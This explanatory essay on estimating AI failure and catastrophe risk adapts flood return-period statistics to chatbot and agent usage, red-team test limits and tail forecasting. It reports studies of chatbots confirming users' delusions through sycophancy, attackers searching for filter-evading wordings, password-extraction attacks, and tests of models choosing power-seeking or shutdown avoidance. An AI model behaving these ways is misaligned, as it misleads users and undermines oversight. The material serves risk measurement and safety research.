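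For rainfall, however, the government is moving away from assuming stationarity. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the national tables of heavy rainfall that engineers use to size drains and culverts. The standard in early 2026 was Atlas 14, whose latest volume assumes stationarity. The first volume of its planned successor, Atlas 15, is to estimate today's odds while allowing for trends in past rainfall, and the second is to use climate models to adjust those estimates for the future, up to 2100. In May 2026, NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) gave September as the expected date for preliminary estimates covering the lower 48 states.

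This division follows the distinction that mattered on the 1,250 rivers. The first volume updates the present odds without extending the trend, and the second bases its forecast on physical models rather than on a line through old data. NOAA's questions for reviewers show that it has also considered giving the future figures by amount of global warming, from 1.5°C to 5°C, instead of by year. As NOAA describes it, a reader could look up the odds of a storm in a world 2°C warmer and judge separately when that will be. The odds for a given amount of warming can then stay valid even if the forecast of warming changes.

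In 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended work on the second volume, according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*. Jeremy Porter of First Street Foundation, a nonprofit that studies climate risk, told the newspaper that the first volume alone would soon be out of date. Engineers use such tables to design culverts and drains that may be meant to last 50 years or more. The Association of State Floodplain Managers later reported in *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* that NOAA was continuing with both volumes. However, Smith (2025), in slides presented for NOAA, described a full release with only one volume, which would contain present-day estimates.

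### The case for dropping return periods

The second dispute is about how to report the odds, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds for every future year. Serinaldi (2015) argued in *Dismissing return periods!* that hydrologists should replace return periods with yearly probabilities and the risk over a stated period.

His argument begins with constant odds, where T = 1/p, so the return period contains the same information as the yearly probability. It adds only a unit, years, which encourages people to think that events follow a schedule.

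When the odds change from year to year, T no longer corresponds to any particular year's probability. Under the definition based on one expected event, the yearly probabilities over T years add up to one, so their average is 1/T. The return period is therefore another way to write an average yearly probability. For the event whose odds start at 0.1% and double every year, that average is about 10% over ten years, although the chance is 0.1% in the first year and 51% in the tenth. The average adds no information to the yearly figures and isn't enough to reconstruct them.

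When the odds change, the return period also no longer has a single definition. The doubling event has a return period of 1,000 years, 9.4 years or about 10 years, depending on the formula. Observing the river could not show which is correct, because all three are calculated from the same odds.

A return period can be defined in more ways when severity has more than one dimension. A flood can be extreme in its peak flow or in its total volume, and each might have a 1% chance of passing its own threshold in a given year. If the two were independent, a flood that passed at least one threshold would be roughly a 50-year event, and one that passed both would be a 10,000-year event. In practice, high peaks and large volumes tend to occur together, which brings the two return periods closer. An engineer still has to specify which kind of event would break the structure, and then needs only the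 probability of that event.

The risk over a stated period avoids these problems because it has one definition, whether or not the odds are constant. The years don't have to be independent either. If one year influences the next, each factor in the formula's product becomes the chance of a safe year *given that all earlier years in the period were safe*.

A river that repeatedly floods five years in a row and then stays within its banks for 45 has a return period of 10 years, measured as the average gap between floods. If floods were independent from year to year, the same return period would mean a 41% chance of at least one flood in five years. Because this river's floods come together, a five-year period that starts at a random point in its cycle has only an 18% chance of including one. An insurer that pays for every flood would also need to know the expected number of floods, since it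 would expect the same number of claims over the long run in both cases.

### The case for keeping them

Defenders of the return period mostly accept this arithmetic, but they argue that the concept is familiar and its problems can be fixed. Volpi and colleagues agreed that the average gap between events can mislead people about the risk of failure when years are dependent. They proposed an *equivalent return period*, the one that would give the same probability of failure if years were independent. By this definition, the clustered river's 18% risk over five years corresponds to a return period of about 26 years. This figure expresses rarity in the usual way and can be converted back to the correct risk, but like any converted return period, it must be reported with the dates it covers.

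In *Return Periods and Return Levels Under Climate Change*, the statistician Daniel Cooley (2013) extended both the expected wait and the expected count to a changing climate. His work shows that a return period can have an exact meaning when the odds change, but it doesn't answer Serinaldi's objection that there are two such meanings.

In *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, Read and Vogel (2015) studied the full distribution of waiting times when the odds change. They found that its shape is more complicated than with constant odds, so the average describes it less well. Their recommendation was close to Serinaldi's. They proposed replacing the average return period with reliability, the probability of getting through a planning period without an event, even where the odds are constant.

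Snapshots are still useful for showing that the odds have changed. *Global changes in 20‐year, 50‐year, and 100‐year river floods* takes the floods that had those return periods in 1970 and estimates how their return periods have changed since. Saying that a former 100-year flood is now, for example, a 60-year flood is easy to understand and requires no forecast. The paper warns that return periods can mislead if nobody updates them. NOAA plans to present the Atlas 15 results as yearly probabilities, from 50% down to 0.1%.

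On this second dispute, Serinaldi's argument is stronger whenever someone must choose a level of protection. When the odds are changing, a return period is clear only if it comes with dates and a definition. The risk over those dates is shorter to state and harder to misunderstand.

### Which arguments depend on rivers?

The arguments about return periods as a measure use only the rules of probability, so they apply to any event whose odds change or whose occurrences cluster, including AI failures. The trade-off between bias and variance also applies to AI failures. Someone who forecasts them assuming that models and usage will stay the same accepts bias in exchange for a simpler estimate, while someone who extends a trend from a few data points accepts more variance to reduce bias.

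The preference for constant odds depends much more on how rivers behave. Luke and colleagues found that assuming constant odds worked for American floods, most of which come from basins that change slowly compared with the length of the record. Hurst also found long memory in nature, and there is no reason to expect it in a product that its developer replaces every few months. Changes to an AI system usually have a known cause and date, because somebody decided to make them. This meets half of Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's condition for a nonstationary model. The other half is a description of the change that extends into the future, which a developer's past release dates don't provide.

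Their fallback, treating unpredictable change as extra randomness, also needs data. A hydrologist can use a century of flood records, covering many wet and dry spells, to estimate how widely conditions vary. An AI system with two years of records and a handful of versions provides very little data for estimating how different the next version might be.

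## What changes from year to year in an AI system's risk?

An analyst has no past AI catastrophes to count, but can build up a yearly figure from smaller quantities, each of which changes for its own reasons. The calculation needs four of them for every kind of use, such as writing software or answering medical questions:

- N, the number of times people use the system in the year, for any purpose
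- s, the share of those uses that are of this kind
- f, the failure rate per use of this kind
- c, the chance that such a failure becomes a catastrophe

Multiplying the four gives the expected number of catastrophes from one kind of use. Adding the results for every kind, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, gives the yearly total, λ:

λ = Σ N × s_i × f_i × c_i

If catastrophes are rare and independent, the expected number per year, λ, is almost equal to the probability of at least one that year. The exact probability is 1 − e^(−λ), so λ = 0.1 means a 9.5% chance.

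Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a chatbot a trillion queries a year and that one in a thousand concerns dangerous chemistry or biology. The model wrongly helps with one in 10,000 of those, and one in a million of these failures leads to catastrophe. No other kind of query can cause one. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.1 a year, or one per 10 trillion queries.

That average doesn't show where the risk comes from. If the developer eliminated every failure in the other 999 billion queries, the expected number of catastrophes would still be 0.1. The expected number would double to 0.2 if the share of dangerous queries rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though the model answered each query as before.

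### Safer queries, riskier years

Now suppose that usage triples every year while the developer halves the chance of catastrophe per query.

| Year | Queries | Catastrophes per query | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 trillion | 1 in 20 trillion | 0.15 |
| 3 | 9 trillion | 1 in 40 trillion | 0.225 |

The expected number of catastrophes over the three years is 0.475, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.475), or about 38%. If nothing had changed, the expected number would have been 0.3 and the chance about 26%. The snapshot return period falls from 10 years to 4.4, even though every model is safer per query than the one before.

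To keep the yearly risk constant while usage triples each year, the developer would have to cut the rate per use by two-thirds each year. Cutting it by three-quarters each year would lower the three-year risk to 21%.

A trillion queries a year is a realistic starting point. According to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*, ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which is about 0.9 trillion a year. In December 2024, they were sending about 1 billion a day.

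The growth rate is harder to pin down. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry in November 2026 as saying that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. At that rate, the number of users would triple in a year. But TechRadar reported more than 500 million weekly users in mid-2025, and growth from there to 1.2 billion is closer to a doubling each year. In the example, a yearly doubling of usage would exactly cancel the halving of the rate and leave the three-year risk at 26%. Extrapolating from the two months of growth instead of the sixteen since mid-2025 would raise that risk to 38%.

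### Steps, drift and attack

A model's failure rate changes in steps, when the developer releases a new version. OpenAI released three families of models between April and September 2026, so a yearly rate has to average several versions, weighted by how much people used each. Suppose a version with half the failure rate replaces the old one on 1 July and traffic doubles the same day. The new version then handles two-thirds of the year's queries, and the average failure rate for the year is two-thirds of the old rate. Weighting by time instead would give three-quarters.

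A release also changes how people use the system. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) summarises a study by OpenAI's economists of that same run of releases. Between April and November, weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for the most advanced reasoning models and 1.4-fold for all models, so the advanced models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. A danger that exists only in the most capable models would have grown much faster than total usage. The economists also found that departments where a new model improved more on a test of professional tasks tended to shift more of their requests to advanced models. The correlation was only 0.34, so capability gains alone would predict next year's usage poorly.

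Usage also changes even when no new model is released. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined OpenAI's classification of a million consumer requests a month. From July 2024 to September 2026, the work-related share fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. People aged 65 and over tripled their share, from 0.9% to 2.7%. A failure rate measured on 2024 traffic would therefore reflect a different mix of people and purposes from ChatGPT's current one. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to measure a rate and the inputs it is applied to.

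Updates to safeguards can raise or lower the failure rate. A stricter filter stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which gives the developer a reason to loosen it later.

Attackers adapt to those safeguards. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a chatbot's filter. Ordinary users will almost never find it. An attacker whose program tries a million random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse and share it. Among attackers who have it, the filter's failure rate rises from one in a million to nearly 100%, until the developer blocks that wording and attackers start searching again. A test on randomly chosen queries would not detect this rise.

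The chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe depends on what people let the system do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions by an agent such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and judged that 73% had a human involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. Both figures can change as users gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced one form of supervision with another. If supervision weakened overall, the same number of mistakes would do more harm.

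### What counts as one use?

A query was a reasonable unit of exposure when each one produced a single answer, but a request to an agent can now start anything from a few seconds to several hours of work. Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. A per-query rate counts a 45-second request and a 45-minute request equally, even though the longer one is about 60 times as likely to fail if every minute of work carries the same risk.

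Users are also making more ambitious requests. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Codex's failure rate per query could therefore have risen even if its models had become more reliable at any given task.

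Other units also have problems. The table shows a hypothetical service with 100 failures in one year and 500 in the next. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent.

| Unit | Number in year 1 | Number in year 2 | Failures per million, year 1 | Failures per million, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 10 million | 20 million | 10 | 25 |
| Conversation | 1 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.2 |
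| Task | 500 million | 2.5 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent-hour | 100 million | 1 billion | 1 | 0.5 |

The developer could truthfully announce that the failure rate per use had halved, even though the number of failures per year had risen two and a half times, to 600.

A school or a parent would want to know the rate per user, but this rate rises when people use the system more. People tend to use it more the longer they have had it, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A rate per conversation can include failures that build up over many messages, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging a delusion, but it counts an exchange of two messages the same as one of two hundred. A rate per task is closest to what people are trying to get done, but it is comparable from year to year only if the tasks stay about equally hard.

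Agent-hours measure how long a system has had the opportunity to fail, but the failure rate per agent-hour depends on the system's speed. If a new model does the same tasks in half the time and fails just as often per task, its failure rate per agent-hour doubles. Agent-hours can also exceed the hours a person spends using the tool, because one person can run many agents at once. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The heaviest 1% of Codex users average more than 60 agent-hours a day, according to a Chinese news report on the Codex study, 爱范儿's *你的Codex 可能只解锁了1%，大神让它一天肝71小时* (2026).

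The choice of unit matters for forecasting because the forecaster has to make an assumption about next year's rate. In the table, only the rate per task stayed the same, so someone who assumed a constant rate per task and correctly predicted the number of tasks would have correctly forecast the expected number of failures in the second year. For a year that has already happened, either unit gives the same expected number. A billion conversations at 0.1 failures per million and 500 million tasks at 0.2 per million both come to 100.

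Developers often can't count usage in the unit they would prefer. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from a business customer's software belong to the same job, so it samples individual tool calls, which overrepresents long jobs with many calls. OpenAI's statistics on ChatGPT messages leave out Codex, which OpenAI thinks is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. Programming's share of ChatGPT requests may therefore have fallen partly because people moved to Codex. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

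### Changed users or a changed model?

One large study shows how hard it is to explain a change in a failure rate, even with access to real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A small Claude model screened out conversations where this risk was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

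| Form | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgements as a matter of course | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many personal decisions, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

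The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. (A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows a rate closer to 9.5% for relationships.) In software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. A modest change in the mix of subjects could therefore change the overall rate substantially. For example, if the rate were 8% for conversations on relationships and 0.5% for all others, an increase in the share on relationships from 5% to 10% would raise the overall rate from about 0.9% to 1.25%, with no change in the model.

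Sharma and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion, if it behaved as Claude did and had similar users. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one in 1,300 conversations has a return period of about a second.

Most of these conversations do no visible harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Based on the frequencies in Anthropic's chart, the first figure is roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and the second is about 2% of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. These fractions are a small-scale version of c, the chance that a failure leads to something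 worse. They are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

The severe rates are also imprecise, because the grader may have counted some moderate cases as severe. When the researchers compared the grader with human labels, more than 95% of its grades came within one level of the human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the grader wrongly graded even 5% of the moderate cases as severe, it would inflate the severe rate by about a quarter.

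Anthropic normally keeps conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied how the rates had changed using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

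New models may have contributed to the rise, but it continued gradually over several months, whereas a change caused only by a release should have been sudden. Riskier subjects became more common, but the rates within those subjects also rose, so the change in subjects doesn't fully explain the increase. Conversations with signs of a vulnerable user increased too. The researchers thought that users might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that different people were now leaving ratings, because they doubted that people's lives had become so much harder in a year. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and emotional conversations then make up a larger share of the rated conversations even if they are no more common overall.

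The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because the users, the models and the habit of leaving ratings all changed together. A new model may also attract different users and encourage existing ones to talk about different things, so the models may have caused some of the change in users. Anthropic reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude distorted users' beliefs, so a test of the models alone could have shown improvement over a period when ratings data showed the opposite.

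Researchers could separate the causes better by randomly assigning users to the old or the new model during the same weeks. The two groups would be alike at the start, and their conversations could then develop differently. Sharma and colleagues list randomised trials among the work still to be done. Researchers could also give old and new models the same conversations up to the user's last message and compare the replies, which would show how much the model had changed. But this would miss how a model's replies affect what the user writes next, which matters because many severe cases develop over dozens of messages.

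### Many failures from one fault

Converting λ to a yearly probability assumes that catastrophes happen independently. But millions of people use copies of the same model version, and every copy has the same flaws, so a single flaw can cause many failures. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of releasing a version with a dangerous fault, that such a version would cause ten catastrophes before anyone withdrew it, and that nothing else can cause one. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 a year, the same as in the example with a trillion queries. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is only 1%. The table compares this system with one whose catastrophes are independent.

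| Measure | Independent catastrophes | One faulty release causes ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any in one year | 9.5% | 1% |
| Chance of any in ten years | 63% | 9.6% |
| Average number in a year that has any | 1.05 | 10 |

The second system would average ten catastrophes per century, so "once in ten years" describes it correctly, as does "a 1% chance per year." Readers given only the first description would expect a catastrophe within a decade, and the second alone would not lead them to expect ten at once.

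Growth in usage also affects the two systems differently. If usage triples, the independent system's expected number of catastrophes rises to 0.3 a year and its yearly probability to 26%. In the other system, a faulty release would now cause 30 catastrophes instead of ten, but the chance of such a release would still be 1%. That chance depends on how often and how carefully the developer releases new versions. If the 1% came from three equally risky releases a year, a switch to monthly releases would raise it to 3.9%, unless smaller, more frequent updates were each less likely to contain a fault. The release is therefore a better unit of exposure than the query for this kind of failure.

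Real systems probably have both kinds of failure. If half of the expected 0.1 catastrophes a year came from independent failures and half from faulty releases that cause ten each, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 5.4%. An analyst who knew only the expected total could not tell whether that chance was 1%, 5.4% or 9.5%.

A developer can limit the damage from a common cause by releasing a new version to a tenth of its users first. A fault that would have caused ten catastrophes then causes one on average, if the developer notices it and withdraws the version in time. The chance of any catastrophe falls much less, from 1% to about 0.6%, because such a fault is still more likely than not to cause at least one catastrophe among the early users.

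Several companies' products can fail together even without a faulty release. An attack that works on one company's chatbot may work on every product built on the same model, and a mistaken update to a shared filter could expose all of those products on the same day. An insurer that covered ten such companies would expect 0.1 claims a year whether or not their failures were linked, but if they were linked, it would need enough money to pay all ten claims at once.

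## How far can a rate from a small test be extended to rarer failures?

To estimate how many times an AI failure will occur in a year, developers need its rate per use, which they usually have to estimate from a test much smaller than real traffic. A test before release might cover thousands of queries, or occasionally millions, while people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025. A failure that occurs once in 100 million queries would probably not appear in the test, but it would occur about 25 times a day at that volume.

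### When a test finds no failures

Suppose that testers try n queries and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the queries are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, just like the chance of n years without a flood. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is almost exactly 3/n for large n. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed for a bound of e as log(0.05)/log(1 − e). For a bound of 1%, the exact formula gives 299 trials and the approximation gives 300.

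Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If the service then handled a billion conversations, the test result would be compatible with anything from no failures to about 30,000. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion conversations without a failure. The test also can't distinguish between very small rates. With a failure rate of one in a million, the test would find no failures 90% of the time, and with a rate of one in a trillion, it would find none almost every time.

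*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If the true failure rate is low enough, finding zero failures in a limited number of independent trials is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge, who also counts borderline answers as failures, can raise the rate enough to measure.

The rule of three also requires knowing how many trials were run and what counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that zero and near-zero results published by AI developers counted different things. OpenAI's counted repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A thousand attempts at one task without a failure give a bound for that task only, and a reported rate of 0% gives no bound unless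 the number of trials is also reported.

### Measuring how close each query comes to a failure

A hydrologist who has never seen a 1,000-year flood still has a record of smaller ones. AI testers have no comparable record if they only note whether each answer was a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, provides a graded measure called the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. Testers can estimate the elicitation probability by sending the same query many times. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

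The forecast then takes five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a forecast made in scores always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, roughly one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, one in 500 the second highest, and so on.
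4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions as samples grow. One is the Gumbel distribution, named after Emil Gumbel, who wrote the 1941 paper on return periods. In its upper tail, the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share follows a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this distribution partly by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training. The analogy doesn't prove that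 the line is right, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its predictions are.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is e^−8 in a typical sample of 100 queries and e^−4 in a typical sample of 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries halves −log p from 8 to 4, which adds 0.69 to the score. If the trend is a straight line, every further tenfold increase adds another 0.69 and halves −log p again.

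| Queries | −log p | Score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | −2.08 | e^−8, or 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | −1.39 | e^−4, or 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | −0.69 | e^−2, or 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 0 | e^−1, or 37% |

The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If each tenfold increase added 30% less to the score than estimated, the last figure would be 22%, and if it added 30% more, the figure would be 52%. Errors of that size are common when a line is fitted to only ten points.

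Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is 37% for 100,000 queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 37%, it is 1 in 100,000.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. It follows the same formula as the risk over a stated period, with queries in place of years.

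Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If the whole tail in the example follows the same line, the worst of 10,000 queries has a 14% chance of producing a failure, but the chance of at least one failure among all 10,000 is about 60%. Over 100,000 queries, the expected number of failures is about nine. Testers who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have had about a 91% chance of finding no failures. Their upper bound under the rule of three would then have been 300 failures in 100,000 queries, so the graded measure gives a much more precise estimate if the tail does follow the line.

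### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on 19 topics. A model without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers measured how likely two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions were to give a particular harmful answer. They then repeatedly picked 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. For aggregate risk, they simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing some queries more than once.

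They compared the results with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
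| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by an average of more than three orders of magnitude, a factor of over 1,000. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

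Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found one reason. The standard way of ranking scores makes the top ones look slightly less rare than they typically are, which raises the forecast even when the true tail is straight. A different ranking formula can remove this bias on average, but forecasts will still vary from one test to the next.

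Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. When the worst-query risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time.

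They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 different sets of operator instructions. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the line's advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

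The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test, because the researchers needed to measure the true answer. Extending a test of 1,000 queries to a service that handles billions a day would mean extrapolating by a factor of more than a million.

### Finding rare failures without waiting for them

Other researchers use *importance sampling*, in which they try to produce the rare failures and then correct for having made them more common. Suppose testers choose queries so that failing ones are 10,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, and 1% of the chosen queries fail. If they count each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure, they get an ordinary rate of one in a million.

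Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied whether a small test can be used to estimate the rates of rarer outputs in very small models. They ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs to find outputs with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling worked best, but it requires finding inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton's alternative was to fit a distribution to a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from it.

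Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches often miss the rarest outputs, which makes the estimate zero. The existing method based on internal activity avoids those zeros but tends to overestimate. Their own estimator generally did better when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because its estimates were too high.

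Importance sampling can also measure a single query's elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then adjusted their estimates for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They also put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with 1.6% of them when each was tried once, but complied at least once with 74% when each was tried 10,000 times.

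The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary access to two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured how often a strange prompt made a model produce at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), which wastes computing power. For Claude at its high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of responses to random prompts exceeded 878 tokens. The researchers then searched for variations on those prompts that also produced responses above 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of these responses exceeded 1,719. The next round raised the threshold to 8,118, and about a third of the responses above it reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries.

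These savings make moderately rare failures much easier to measure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Random sampling would need about 100 million trials to measure a rate of 0.01% that precisely. But researchers have checked such estimates mainly for failures common enough to count or in models small enough to run billions of times. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at probabilities much lower than those they could confirm by direct sampling.

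### When real queries differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because they split a single pool of queries at random.

Schwarzer and Niekum repeated this kind of random split with real prompts, using about 86,000 marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The tests contained only 44 prompts, less than half the number in the original study's smallest tests, so these factors probably overstate the error of a larger test. But more data didn't remove the problem in an analysis of a similar measure, where the average forecast was too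 low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. This suggests that the tail was not straight.

Even a test that is a fair sample can miss a rare and dangerous kind of query. If one query in a million uses an unusual trick, a test of 100,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a billion real queries would contain about 1,000. The highest scores in the test would then come from ordinary queries, and the trend in those scores may not predict how the model responds to the trick.

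Forecast error grows when the test doesn't match deployment. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret, then forecast how likely it was to reveal it. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude) when test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture. They were off by a factor of about 5,000 (3.7 orders of magnitude) when the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt to get the password and deployment contained the other kinds.

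They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in the worst query of a large enough deployment. A developer can allow for this difference if there is a limit on how much more common dangerous queries can become. For example, if the share of queries above every high score is at most ten times what it was in the test, the developer can forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this would raise the worst-query risk for 10,000 queries from 14% to 37%. But nobody can set such a limit for attackers, who can reuse and share any wording that works.

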